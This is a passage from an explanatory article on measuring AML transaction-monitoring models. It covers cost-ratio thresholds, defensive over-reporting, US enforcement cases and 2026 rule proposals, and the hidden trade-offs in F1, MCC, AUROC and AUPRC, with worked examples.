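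A bank may have too few analysts to use the cheapest threshold. Suppose they can review only 1,000 alerts. At setting B, they would review every alert and find 500 real cases. If the bank lowered the threshold to A without hiring anyone, and analysts picked alerts at random, they would find only about 100. If they started with the highest scores instead, they would review the same 1,000 alerts as at B.

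The cost rule is still useful here because it measures the loss from limited staffing. At a ratio of 50, moving from B to A is worth 166 real cases after subtracting the cost of the false alerts. Managers can compare that gain with other uses of four analysts. Capacity is fixed this week but can change over several years, and U.S. Bank incurred a penalty after capping its alerts.

The rule also assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 4% of the transactions scored at 4% are positive. Many models produce scores that are not calibrated. If a model is trained with each positive weighted 999 times as heavily as a negative, its scores are far too high, and a transaction with a true probability of 0.1% would score about 50%. Applying the 4.3% threshold to these scores would flag almost any transaction with a true probability above one in 22,000. Analysts can correct for a known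 weighting, or they can stop treating the scores as probabilities and count the real cases in each band of alerts, as in the comparison between A and B. Below the lowest threshold the bank has used, there are no reliable labels for checking either method.

A badly designed score may rank cases in the wrong order. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) concerns the broker Merrill Lynch, which relied on the monitoring system of its parent, Bank of America. The system grouped related alerts and gave each group a risk score. Staff investigated only groups that scored 20 or more. Groups that stayed below 20 could expire after 13 months without anyone looking at them.

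The two firms regularly sampled groups that scored below the 20-point line. For some types, the estimated share that would lead to a SAR if investigated was high, and in some instances higher than for groups at or above the line. No single cut-off on such a score can minimise cost, because lowering it brings in low-yield groups along with high-yield ones. The firms needed to rescore the groups or give the high-yield types a separate, lower threshold.

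### Why banks may report too much

A bank that minimises its own costs may still file too many reports. Takáts (2007) models this in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. In the model, a bank observes its customers' transactions and decides which to report, and the government uses the reports to decide what to investigate. The bank is never certain which transactions are laundering, and the government can't verify afterwards what the bank knew. The government can fine the bank for not reporting a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but it doesn't fine the bank for reporting an innocent one.

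In a simplified version, suppose a report costs the bank €200 to file, and the authorities discover 2% of unreported laundering transactions and fine the bank €100,000 for each. An unreported laundering transaction then costs the bank an average of €2,000, so it reports any transaction with a laundering probability above 200 / 2,000, or 10%. This is the same cost-minimising rule, applied to the bank's private costs. The threshold falls to 1% if the fine rises to €1 million, and to 0.05% if it rises to €20 million, which is below the 0.1% prevalence in the running example. At that point the bank would do best to report even a transaction it knew nothing about, and would have no reason to examine any.

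At that extreme, the reports are no more informative than no reports at all, but over-reporting does harm well before that point. Suppose the police can investigate 500 reports. If the bank at setting A reports only its 800 real cases, all 500 investigations concern real laundering. If it defensively reports all 8,000 alerts and the police can't tell them apart, only about 50 do. The bank's recall is still 80%, and its recorded precision rises to 100%.

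Takáts uses the model to argue for lower fines and a fee for each report. In the simplified version, a €200 fee would double the cost of filing and therefore double the threshold. Fines shouldn't fall to zero, because the bank would then have no reason to monitor anything. As evidence, Takáts points out that US banks filed more reports as fines rose, while money-laundering prosecutions fell. This is consistent with the model but doesn't prove it, because prosecutors' priorities also changed after the September 2001 attacks.

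The model probably exaggerates how much weak reports hinder investigators. Real reports contain names, amounts and an explanation, so investigators don't have to choose blindly. A report that looked weak when the bank filed it may also become useful once its subject is under investigation, since units such as the Dutch one match their databases against existing suspects. Excess reports do the most harm when investigators are looking for unknown criminals and have no name to search for.

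### What large penalties punish

In Takáts's model, a bank pays a fine for each laundering transaction it fails to report. The cost ratio depends on whether real penalties work this way. If they do, a bank has good reason to lower its thresholds and file defensively.

In the best-known case, TD Bank agreed in October 2024 to pay $3.1 billion to resolve allegations that it had failed to implement adequate controls, as ABA Banking Journal's *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations* (2024) reports. The Department of Justice found that the bank had added no new scenarios to its transaction monitoring from 2014 through 2022, despite known deficiencies. The bank had also deliberately excluded whole categories of payment, including all domestic automated clearing-house transfers and most cheques. As a result, 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored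 between January 2018 and April 2024. Prosecutors linked this to a "flat cost paradigm" that senior executives put ahead of an adequate AML programme.

No choice of threshold could have fixed this. If suspicious payments had been spread evenly across the bank's volume, even a perfect classifier on the 8% that was monitored would have had a recall by value of 8%. The OCC found "significant, long-standing, systemic breakdowns" in the bank's monitoring and restricted its growth (OCC, 2024), a penalty not included in the $3.1 billion.

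The charge also covered missed cases. FinCEN, whose own penalty was $1.3 billion, found that TD Bank had wilfully failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion, and the Justice Department says the failures enabled three laundering networks. But FinCEN's penalties aren't proportional to the value of the unreported transactions. TD Bank's penalty was about 87 cents per unreported dollar, while Bank of America's was at most 24 cents. At TD Bank's rate, Bank of America would have paid over $4 billion. TD Bank's penalty therefore seems to punish missing controls, with the missed cases as evidence of the consequences.

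Other recent cases have a similar pattern, in which the institution had been warned about a specific gap and left it open:

- Merrill Lynch's samples showed at least as early as April 2020 that some groups below 20 points would lead to SARs, but the threshold stayed where it was until December 2023. The SEC imposed a $7.5 million penalty, and Merrill settled without admitting the findings.
- UBS Financial Services paid $125 million in August 2026. A central reason, according to the law firm Troutman, was its failure to fix monitoring problems identified in a 2018 order, which left more than 50,000 foreign-currency wires unmonitored.
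- At Bank of America, the OCC's December 2024 order found a "systemic failure" to set appropriate thresholds for turning alerts into investigations, in words quoted by Vixio's *Latest Payments News*.

It is safer for banks to sample below the line and act on the results than not to sample, even though the results can be used against them, as in the Merrill case. US firms must report activity that they know, suspect or have "reason to suspect" is illicit, and the SEC concluded that the sampling results had given Merrill such a reason. A firm that did not sample would have less evidence against it, but that is a poor defence. US banks are also required to test their programmes, and FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the order against Bank of America, treats reckless disregard and wilful blindness as forms of "willful" violation.

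A bank with few false alerts can still face regulatory action. Willkie (2026) describes an OCC order against a bank whose automated triage system had closed a very high percentage of its alerts, including some that deserved further review.

The expected penalty for one more miss therefore depends heavily on its cause. It is probably close to zero if a well-tested model misses an unfamiliar scheme, but it may be large if the case falls in a gap that the bank's own staff have documented. A single C_FN for every miss can't represent this difference. Defensive filing also gives little protection against misses in documented gaps, because the bank can only file reports on activity it has looked at. However, published orders are a selective sample. Examiners can also privately criticise a bank for not filing individual reports, which may be why compliance officers file defensively.

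### The US proposals of April and July 2026

On 7 April 2026 FinCEN proposed new requirements for AML programmes that would write some of this distinction into US rules, and the OCC and two other banking agencies issued a companion proposal. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) separates establishing a programme (designing it and keeping it up to date) from maintaining it (carrying it out). FinCEN generally wouldn't take enforcement action against a bank that had properly established its programme unless there was a "significant or systemic failure" to maintain it. The same test would apply to significant supervisory actions, and a banking agency planning one would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice.

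The Federal Reserve, which hadn't joined in April, published its own version on 7 July. Morrison Foerster says this version focuses on significant or systemic failures rather than "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones.

If banks believed these assurances, the private cost of an isolated miss would fall, and so would their incentive to file defensively. This is close to what Takáts recommends. FinCEN would also consider whether a bank provides highly useful information to law enforcement, and whether it uses tools such as AI that demonstrate its programme's effectiveness. The first factor gives banks some reason to care about the quality of their reports as well as the number. FinCEN also says it shares the industry's concerns about applying general model-risk principles to AML programmes.

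The protection has several gaps. The law firm Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) points out that the proposal wouldn't make it harder for regulators to act against a bank that had failed to establish a programme. A bank that didn't update its programme as its risks changed could be treated as having failed to establish one. Regulators would also have discretion over what counts as significant or systemic. A threshold set too high could be treated as a fault in design or in implementation, and only a fault in implementation would get the extra protection.

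The limits on enforcement would cover only banks, so they wouldn't have helped Merrill Lynch or UBS Financial Services, which are broker-dealers. They also wouldn't have helped TD Bank much, because the OCC had already called its failures significant and systemic. The proposal also leaves in place the duty to report suspicious transactions, which is separate from the duty to run a programme.

Haque (2026) reports in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* that critics and supporters disagree about whether the overhaul would make supervision smarter or weaker. The Bank of America penalty, which came six months after the first proposal, suggests that regulators are still interested in large failures. It is weaker evidence about smaller failures, where the proposed test would make the most difference.

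Neither proposal was final in late October 2026. Comments on the April proposal closed on 9 June, and according to Orrick the changes would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues a final rule. Even if FinCEN issued that rule in December 2026, the existing requirements would apply until December 2027.

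## F1 and other scores that combine precision and recall

A bank that hasn't agreed on a cost ratio may still want a single number for ranking models. The usual choice is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Setting A has an F1 of 1,600 / 9,000, or 0.18. Setting B has an F1 of 1,000 / 2,000, or 0.50. A system that flags nothing has an F1 of 0 by the second formula and an undefined F1 by the first.

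F1 comes from research on search engines. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, trace it to a 1979 textbook by Van Rijsbergen, who wanted one score for a list of retrieved documents. A search engine correctly leaves out a vast number of irrelevant documents, and *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) notes that adding more can't inflate a score that ignores them. Likewise, if the bank in the running example also scored 10 million salary payments and flagged none of them, accuracy would rise at both settings but F1 would stay the same.

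### Why one low rate pulls the score down

The ordinary average of precision and recall is 45% for setting A and 50% for setting B. Flagging every transaction would give a higher average than either, just above 50%, with a precision of 0.1% and a recall of 100%. The F1 of this approach is only 0.002, because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is never more than twice the smaller of the two.

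F1 therefore also barely changes with recall when precision is low. If A caught the 200 positives it missed and kept its precision at 10%, its F1 would rise only from 0.178 to 0.182. At a precision of 5%, which is typical of rule-based monitoring, a system that catches half of all laundering has an F1 of 0.091, and one that catches all of it has an F1 of 0.095.

Van Rijsbergen argued for the harmonic mean on the grounds that users will give up some precision for more recall, but become less willing with each further trade. Christen and colleagues reply that the geometric mean also fits this description, so the choice looks arbitrary. They add that F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, does not estimate the probability of anything, although precision and recall each do.

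Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, offer a version that is easier to read, called F-star:

F-star = F1 / (2 − F1) = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

F-star is the Jaccard overlap between the list of alerts and the list of positives. It is 9.8% for A and 33% for B. F-star is easier to explain than F1, but it always ranks models in the same order, so it builds in the same trade-off between precision and recall.

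### The threshold that gives the highest F1

The denominator of F1 is the number of alerts plus the number of positives:

F1 = 2TP / (alerts + positives)

Suppose a bank considers one more alert, on a transaction that has a probability p of being positive. On average, the alert adds 2p to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom. This raises the fraction only if 2p is greater than its current value, so the alert is worth adding when

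p > F1 / 2

To maximize F1, the bank can keep lowering the threshold until doing so no longer raises F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that if the scores are calibrated, the best threshold is half the highest attainable F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the best threshold is never above 50%.

At setting B, an extra alert must have a more than 25% chance of being a true positive to raise F1. Of the 7,000 alerts that A adds, 4.3% are true positives, so adding them all lowers F1 sharply.

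### The cost ratio hidden in F1

The threshold that minimises cost is 1 / (1 + cost ratio), as the previous section showed. Setting this equal to F1 / 2 gives the cost ratio implied by maximising F1:

cost ratio = 2 / F1 − 1

If 0.50 is the best attainable F1, the ratio is 3, so one missed case counts as much as three false alerts. That is far below the ratio of about 22 at which A and B are equally good. (The ratio is also one divided by F-star.)

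*Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015) reaches the same ratio without assuming calibrated scores. It shows that the classifier with the highest F1 also has the lowest weighted error total if each miss has a weight of 1 − F1/2 and each false alert has a weight of F1/2, where F1 is the best attainable value. With a best F1 of 0.50, these weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The weighted error total is then 500 for B and 1,950 for A.

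Models can tie on F1 while doing very different jobs. All three of these have an F1 of 0.50 on the running example's data:

| Real cases caught | False alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 50 | 87.5% | 35% |
| 500 | 500 | 50% | 50% |
| 800 | 1,400 | 36% | 80% |

Models further down the table catch more real cases, but each extra case comes with three more false alerts. A bank that thinks missing a real case is worse than three false alerts should choose the last model, but F1 does not score that model higher than the others. Christen and colleagues recommend always reporting precision and recall alongside F1.

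A fixed ratio of 3 might suit some bank. The difficulty is that the ratio depends on how good the model is.

| Best attainable F1 | Threshold | False alerts equal to one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45% | 1.2 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 3 |
| 0.18 | 9% | 10 |
| 0.02 | 1% | 99 |

Suppose a bank replaces a model whose best F1 is 0.18 with one whose best is 0.50, and sets both thresholds to maximise F1. A transaction with a 15% chance of being suspicious would no longer trigger an alert, even though neither the harm from laundering nor the cost of an analyst's hour has changed.

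Raising the threshold for a better model may make sense if the review team has a fixed size, because the model produces more strong alerts and leaves the team less time for doubtful ones. The right threshold then depends on how many alerts the team can review, and F1 doesn't account for that number.

Lipton and colleagues prove that when a model gives every case the same score, flagging everything yields the highest expected F1. In the running example, this would produce a million alerts and an F1 of 0.002, and one miss would count as much as 1,000 false alerts.

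### Weights that depend on the model being judged

Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, make a related criticism. Their subject is record linkage, which means working out which database records refer to the same person or thing. They rewrite F1 as an ordinary weighted average:

F1 = w × recall + (1 − w) × precision, where w = positives / (alerts + positives)

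For setting B, w is 1,000 / 2,000, so precision and recall have equal weight. For setting A, w is 1,000 / 9,000, so recall has only an eighth of the weight of precision. Hand and Christen argue that their relative importance should depend on the problem and the user, not on the method being evaluated. In a later review with Kirielle, they compare letting the weights vary with the method to measuring with an elastic ruler.

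Because a single false alert hardly changes a precision calculated over 8,000 alerts, A's low weight on recall is consistent with the previous table, where one miss counts as much as ten false alerts at an F1 of 0.18.

The harmonic mean in F1 treats precision and recall equally, and these weights appear only when the formula is rewritten. But the implied cost ratio changes from model to model however the formula is written.

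Hand and Christen propose setting each model's threshold so that all the models flag the same number of cases. The weights are then the same for every model, which makes the comparison fair. But when the numbers of alerts and positives are the same for every model, the one with the most true positives also has the highest precision, recall and F1. The bank could therefore just count the real cases each model found, because F1 would add no information.

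### F-beta

F-beta lets the evaluator give recall more weight, or less:

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

F1 is the version with β = 1. Van Rijsbergen described β as how many times more importance the user attaches to recall than to precision. A bank that worries about missed cases might therefore choose F2, which is 0.33 for A and still 0.50 for B. A scores higher than B only if β is above about 3.3.

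The hidden cost ratio explains why. By the result of Puthiya Parambath and colleagues, it is

cost ratio = (1 + β²) / F-beta − 1

When the best F2 is 0.50, one miss counts as much as nine false alerts. This is more than the "twice as important" that β = 2 suggests, but not enough to favour A over B. At the value of β where A and B tie, one miss counts as much as 22.3 false alerts, which is also the break-even point in the earlier cost calculation.

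A bank could therefore choose β to match its own cost ratio, but the match would hold for only one level of performance. If a better model reached an F-beta of 0.80 with the same β, the implied ratio would fall from 22 to about 14. The bank would have to recalculate β for every model to keep its priorities fixed. It is simpler to use the cost ratio directly by calculating expected cost or net benefit.

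### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells of the confusion matrix:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the true labels and the model's decisions. A value of 1 means perfect classification, 0 means no better than chance, and −1 means that every decision is wrong. Setting A scores 0.28 and setting B scores 0.50.

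Some researchers want the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to replace F1. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, calls the F-measure "based on a mistake" and unsuitable in most contexts. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) reports the common objection that F1 can mislead on imbalanced data because it ignores true negatives.

For a model that scores all of a bank's transactions, including the true negatives makes almost no difference. Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves that as the number of true negatives grows, MCC approaches

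√(precision × recall)

which doesn't contain true negatives either. This geometric mean is 0.283 for A, compared with an exact MCC of 0.281. For B the two values are 0.5000 and 0.4995.

MCC and F1 can still disagree, because a low value in one rate pulls a geometric mean down less than a harmonic mean. Suppose a second model catches 900 of the 1,000 positives and raises 2,100 false alerts. Its F1 is 0.45, below B's, but its MCC is 0.52, above B's. Many banks would prefer this model, since it catches 400 more real cases and raises only four more false alerts for each one.

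However, the cost ratio implied by MCC also shifts. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) shows that the product of precision and recall peaks where the threshold equals half the precision. When negatives are plentiful, MCC is close to the square root of that product, which peaks at the same threshold, so its implied cost ratio is about 2 / precision − 1. If B has the best attainable MCC, that ratio is 3, the same as for F1.

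The argument for MCC is much stronger for triage models, especially where many alerts are genuine. By the end of the money-mule deployment described earlier, about 89% of alerts were genuine. A triage model that escalated every alert would have a precision of 89%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.94 without distinguishing genuine alerts from false ones. Its MCC would be undefined because, as *The Dutch Draw* (2022) points out, the denominator is zero when a model gives every case the same answer. Software often reports 0 in that situation, which is a fair score for a model that treats all alerts alike.

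Christen and colleagues recommend F1 only where there is clear evidence that one class doesn't matter. An alert-generating model comes close to meeting this condition, because nobody benefits from a longer list of ordinary payments that the bank correctly ignored. In triage, true negatives do matter, because they are the false alerts that the model correctly closed, and closing them is the model's purpose.

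The next table compares the cost ratios implied by these metrics, assuming that setting B gives the best attainable F1, MCC and F2.

| Metric | False alerts equal to one miss | Running example | What changes the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| F1 | 2 / F1 − 1 | 3 | The model's F1 |
| MCC | About 2 / precision − 1 | 3 | The model's precision |
| F2 | 5 / F2 − 1 | 9 | The model's F2 |
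| Balanced accuracy | Negatives / positives | 999 | Prevalence |

Setting A is better than B when a miss is worse than about 22 false alerts, and balanced accuracy is the only metric in the table that ranks A above B. If managers agreed that a miss was between 50 and 500 times as bad as a false alert, none of these metrics would reflect their view.

### Positive-class, macro, weighted and micro F1

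The F1 values so far all treat the suspicious class as the positive one. An evaluator can also calculate F1 for the innocent class by swapping the roles of the two classes:

negative-class F1 = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

This is 0.996 for A and 0.9995 for B. There are three common ways to combine the two classes:

- Macro F1 is the plain average of the two F1 values.
- Weighted F1 is their average in proportion to the size of each class.
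- Micro F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of both classes before applying the formula. With two classes, every error is a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other, so the result is the same as accuracy.

| | Positive-class F1 | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flag nothing** | 0 | 0.50 | 0.9985 | 0.9990 |
| **Setting A** | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.9955 | 0.9926 |
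| **Setting B** | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.9990 | 0.9990 |

An F1 of 0.50 reported without naming the version could come from setting B or from a system that never raises an alert. Weighted and micro F1 have all the problems of accuracy, and both rank a system that flags nothing above setting A. Macro F1 puts the three in a reasonable order, but its scale is misleading because half of the score comes from a class that is almost impossible to get wrong. Yap and Mohd Salleh's naive Bayes model, which found no laundering, would have a macro F1 of 0.50. Their random forest, which found 3 of 116 cases, would have 0.51.

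The gap between these versions can be large. Li and Laux (2026), in *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering*, trained four types of model to recognise illicit Bitcoin addresses. They trained each type on the dataset's existing features, then again with nine more that describe an address's place in the payment network. They used the first 34 time periods for training and the last 15 for testing.

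| Model | Precision | Recall | Positive-class F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, with network features | 0.708 | 0.064 | 0.118 | 0.965 |
| Gradient boosting, original features | 0.869 | 0.534 | 0.662 | 0.980 |
| Gradient boosting, with network features | 0.938 | 0.841 | 0.887 | 0.992 |

The logistic regression missed about 94% of the illicit addresses and still had a micro F1 of 0.965. The published figures imply that about 3.6% of the test cases were illicit, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have scored about 0.964. The network features raised the recall of gradient boosting from 53% to 84%, but its micro F1 rose only from 0.980 to 0.992.

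Li and Laux state that micro F1 equals accuracy here and is dominated by the majority class, so they compare models mainly by positive-class F1. Positive-class F1 is a sensible choice between the two, but it fits poorly with their view that missed illicit addresses are particularly important. When F1 is 0.887, one missed address lowers it only as much as 1.25 false alerts, compared with 16 when F1 is 0.118, the logistic regression's score. About two-thirds of the addresses in the dataset have no label, so none of these scores cover them.

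The name "micro F1" isn't fully standard either. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues describe a version from information extraction that leaves out the uninteresting default class. With two classes, this version equals positive-class F1. A reader who sees a micro F1 of 0.89 therefore needs the formula to interpret it.

When a model sorts cases into many types, an average F1 score can hide poor results for some of them. Lipton and colleagues trained a model to tag biomedical articles with any of 26,853 subject terms, then chose a threshold for each term to maximise macro F1. The model had learned almost nothing about some rare terms. The threshold that maximises F1 for such a term is close to zero, so the system applied several of these terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents. The overall score hid these errors because macro F1 averages over all the terms.

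A bank could have the same problem with a model that labels alerts by type of laundering. If the model can't recognise a rare type, such as trade-based laundering, maximising macro F1 would encourage the bank to attach that label to nearly every alert. Reporting F1, precision and recall separately for each type would reveal this.

### What F1 is good for

In *Blazing AML*, Ye, Laxman and colleagues (2026) chose F1 for the usual reasons: it balances precision and recall, and it doesn't reward a model for labelling every transaction legitimate. They search payment networks for laundering patterns, such as money that splits across several accounts and then comes back together. They then count how many patterns each transaction belongs to and give the counts to a classifier.

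Their published confusion matrix supports the second reason. The test set held 1,015,669 simulated transactions, 1,797 of them laundering. The model raised 589 alerts, of which 558 were correct. Its accuracy was 99.87%, but flagging nothing would have scored 99.82%, so a useful model looks almost worthless by accuracy. Its F1 was 0.47, compared with 0 for flagging nothing. F1 would also have helped Yap and Mohd Salleh, because their random forest would have ranked first with 0.03, ahead of two models at 0.

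F1 is also convenient for comparing models on a shared dataset, where the labels and prevalence are the same for every model. On the dataset used for the confusion matrix, Ye and colleagues report that F1 rose from 0.11 with basic transaction data to 0.47 with all the pattern counts. The type of classifier and the test data stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the patterns help.

The BlazingAML paper also compares its system with FraudGT, a slower neural network, on six datasets from IBM's simulator. FraudGT had the higher F1 on the two small and two medium datasets, and BlazingAML on the two large ones. The widest gap was 0.70 for FraudGT against 0.46 for BlazingAML. The paper calls its system 4.9 times faster "with the same level of accuracy", which is too generous given that gap. Without F1 or a similar score, readers could not easily have checked the claim.

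But these are only arguments for preferring F1 to accuracy. The rarity of positives doesn't determine how serious a miss is, so it doesn't justify Ye and colleagues' claim that F1 is the most appropriate metric for such imbalanced data. Their model had a precision of 95% and a recall of 31%, missing 1,239 laundering transactions while raising only 31 false alerts. A bank that would accept 22 false alerts to catch one more case should use a much lower threshold. The model's F1 of 0.47 doesn't show that misses far outnumber false alerts, and it is close to the 0.50 of setting B, which catches half the positives and raises as many false alerts as true ones.

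The comparison with FraudGT has the same weakness. Since it gives only F1, a reader can't tell whether FraudGT's lead on the smaller datasets came from catching more laundering or from raising fewer false alerts. If precision and recall were given separately, a bank short of analysts and a bank under investigation for missed reports might disagree about which model is better.

F1 is also hard to compare across datasets, because precision depends on prevalence. On the two large datasets, BlazingAML scored 0.58 where laundering was more common and 0.18 where it was less common. Ye and colleagues attribute such gaps to the larger number of laundering examples to learn from, which is probably part of the reason. But F1 would have fallen even if the model had separated the two classes equally well. If setting B kept the same recall and false-positive rate while prevalence fell from 0.1% to 0.05%,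 its F1 would drop from 0.50 to 0.40. At 0.01%, it would be 0.15.

Simulated data also include a complete list of positives, which is needed to calculate F1 and which a bank doesn't have. If a bank learned of only a quarter of its misses, as in the earlier example, setting B's recorded F1 would rise from 0.50 to 0.62, while A's would rise only from 0.178 to 0.181. B's lead would widen because it misses more positives than A, so more of its misses would go unrecorded.

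## Ranking measures across all thresholds

F1, accuracy and the other metrics so far all need a threshold. Researchers often compare models before anyone has chosen a threshold, so they measure how well each model ranks positives above negatives across all possible thresholds. The two usual measures are the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

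### The ROC curve

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate. To draw it, an evaluator starts with a threshold above every score, where both rates are zero, and lowers it past one case at a time. In the running example, each positive moves the curve up by 1/1,000 and each negative moves it right by 1/999,000. The curve passes through setting B, at a false-positive rate of 0.05% and a recall of 50%, then through setting A, at 0.72% and 80%. It ends where the model flags everything and both rates are 100%.

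AUROC is the area under this curve. Beam (2023) explains in *Resolving power* that it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Prevalence does not affect AUROC, because recall depends only on the positives and the false-positive rate only on the negatives.

The running example has only two settings, so calculating its AUROC requires an assumption about the rest of the ranking. Suppose positives and negatives are evenly mixed within each of three bands: above B's threshold, between the two thresholds, and below A's. The AUROC is then 0.90. More than 99% of that area lies to the right of setting A, at thresholds where the bank would raise more than 7,200 false alerts. Halfway along the horizontal axis, the bank would raise about 500,000 false alerts.

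### The precision–recall curve

The precision–recall curve plots precision against recall. Average precision is the common estimate of the area under the curve. To calculate it, the evaluator goes down a ranked list, notes the precision at each positive, and averages these values over all the positives.

Under the same assumption about the three bands, the running example has an AUPRC of 0.30. The 1,000 transactions above B's threshold contribute 82% of this, and the 992,000 below A's threshold contribute 0.3%. The two areas therefore reflect almost entirely different parts of the same ranking.

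A random ranking has the same expected precision at every threshold, so its AUPRC equals the prevalence, which is 0.001 here. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) uses the same baseline for a model that gives every case the same score. If prevalence fell to 0.0001 while recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same at every threshold, the example's AUPRC would drop from 0.30 to 0.05, but its AUROC would still be 0.90.

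This makes AUPRC hard to average or compare across datasets. Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *GARG-AML Against Smurfing*, tested ways of finding criminals who split money between many accounts. The share of accounts involved in laundering ranged from 0.06% to 74% across their simulated networks. The researchers acknowledge that the changing baseline makes the AUPRC values hard to compare, so they also ranked the methods on each network and averaged the ranks.

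### Reading an AUPRC of 0.13

An AUPRC is hard to interpret without its baseline. For example, in *Machine Learning Based Risk Scoring for Money Mule Detection*, a master's thesis from the University of Tartu, Hiiu and Karumaa (2025) used data from Swedbank to score private customers by how likely they were to be money mules. Their best AUPRC was 0.1314 out of a possible 1. This is roughly 110 times the baseline, because only about 0.12% of the customers in the test data were known mules.

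The thesis tried 36 combinations of model and sampling method. These four show how much the results varied:

| Model | AUROC | AUPRC, validation data | AUPRC, test data | AUPRC after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, mules oversampled | 0.976 | 0.090 | 0.131 | 0.098 |
| XGBoost, no resampling | 0.963 | 0.100 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| CatBoost, no resampling | 0.961 | 0.113 | 0.123 | Not reported |
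| Logistic regression, weighted | 0.940 | 0.036 | 0.040 | Not reported |

XGBoost and CatBoost both combine many decision trees, and both are clearly better than logistic regression here. The order among the top three is much less certain. When Hiiu and Karumaa retrained the two XGBoost models with the same settings, the one without resampling did better. They recommend the oversampled version because it had the highest AUPRC on the test data, but the highest of 36 results is probably high partly by chance. If they had used the validation data, which are meant for choosing a model, they would have chosen CatBoost.

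The data also limit what these scores can show. For mules, the thesis used the six months before each confirmed fraudulent transaction, drawn from several years, but for legitimate customers it used one recent six-month period. A model could therefore score well partly by recognising older data. The legitimate customers were also a sample of the bank's active customers, so the AUPRC for the whole customer base could be quite different.

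### The dispute over AUPRC

Many AML researchers prefer AUPRC because positives are rare. With so many negatives, a low false-positive rate can still produce a great many false alerts, as setting A's 0.72% does. The Dutch Banking Association warns that AUROC can look deceptively high for this reason, and considers AUPRC more informative for transaction monitoring. Hiiu and Karumaa agree, as do Deprez and colleagues. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a general review, makes the same argument for any imbalanced data.

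Lim, Tae and colleagues (2027), in *TRACK*, scored accounts in a real interbank payment network over successive time windows, and about 1.3% of the test cases were positive. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.993 and their own model, TRACK, had 0.995, so the two look almost equally good by that measure. Their average precision differed more, at 0.539 for logistic regression and 0.672 for TRACK.

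In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the general claim that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. They searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

They argue that a metric for comparing models should be judged by whether it rises for the right improvements, and that a high-looking value is no reason to reject it. In the interbank results, for example, the distance from a perfect AUROC fell from 0.007 with logistic regression to 0.005 with TRACK, and the distance from a perfect average precision fell from 0.461 to 0.328. Both are reductions of a little under 30%, although the AUROC figures are too rounded for an exact comparison.

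The two measures do differ in how they weight ranking mistakes. McDermott and colleagues write them in a form that makes this visible:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − average of [(1 − prevalence) × FPR / share of cases flagged]

Both averages are taken over the positives, with the threshold set at each positive's score in turn. The expression in square brackets is the share of alerts that are false. AUPRC divides each false-positive rate by the share of cases flagged. That share is tiny at the top of the list, so false alerts there count for much more.

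A single correction shows the size of the effect. Suppose a negative is ranked immediately above a positive, and an improved model swaps them. AUROC rises by 1 / (positives × negatives), wherever the pair is. Average precision rises by about

precision / (alerts × positives)

where precision and alerts are the values at that point in the list. In the running example, any swap raises AUROC by about one billionth. A swap at B's threshold raises average precision by about 500 billionths, and one at A's threshold by about 12.5 billionths, or a fortieth as much.

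Correcting a higher-scored mistake raises AUPRC more than correcting a lower-scored one if precision falls steadily down the list, as it roughly does for most useful models. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that this always holds, which is slightly too strong. Suppose a list starts with ten negatives, followed by 11 positives, one negative and one positive. Correcting the mistake at ranks 10 and 11 raises precision at that positive from 1/11 to 1/10, a gain of 0.009. Correcting the one at ranks 22 and 23 raises it from 12/23 to 12/22, a gain of 0.024.

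### Groups with different prevalence

The same weighting can favour some groups of customers over others. If positives are much more common in one group, that group will usually fill most of the top of the list, where corrections raise AUPRC most. McDermott and colleagues prove that if the model's scores are accurate probabilities for the group where positives are rarer, then as the prevalence of positives in that group approaches zero, the correction that raises AUPRC most almost certainly lies entirely within the other group.

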